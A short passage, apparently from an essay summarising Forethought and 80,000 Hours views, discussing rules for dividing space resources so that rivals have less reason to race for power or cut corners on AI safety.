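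Even so, holding the contest earlier could save a great deal, because the rivals have little to spend before space settlement begins. But an early agreement that did not change the race for power would not remove the risk that rivals take dangerous shortcuts with AI.

A rule for dividing space resources can reduce the incentive to race if shares don't depend on who gets there first. For example, equal shares for every person alive on a past date would give nobody a reason to build more rockets. Rivals would still argue over which rule to adopt, and the powerful would resist one that gave them less than they could take. They might accept less if they were unsure who would be ahead by the time settlement began, since an agreement would then insure them against losing. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on acquiring space resources, which would leave time to work out a fair division but would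 need enforcement.

80,000 Hours thinks states may find it easier to agree about the distant future than about asteroid mining or debris. Any one nation is less likely than humanity to last that long, so its government has less reason to fight for a far-off advantage and might make concessions to show goodwill. 80,000 Hours says it is not obvious that this happens in practice. If it does, the opportunity could end once AI-empowered actors with much longer time horizons start to value distant galaxies nearly as much as nearby resources.
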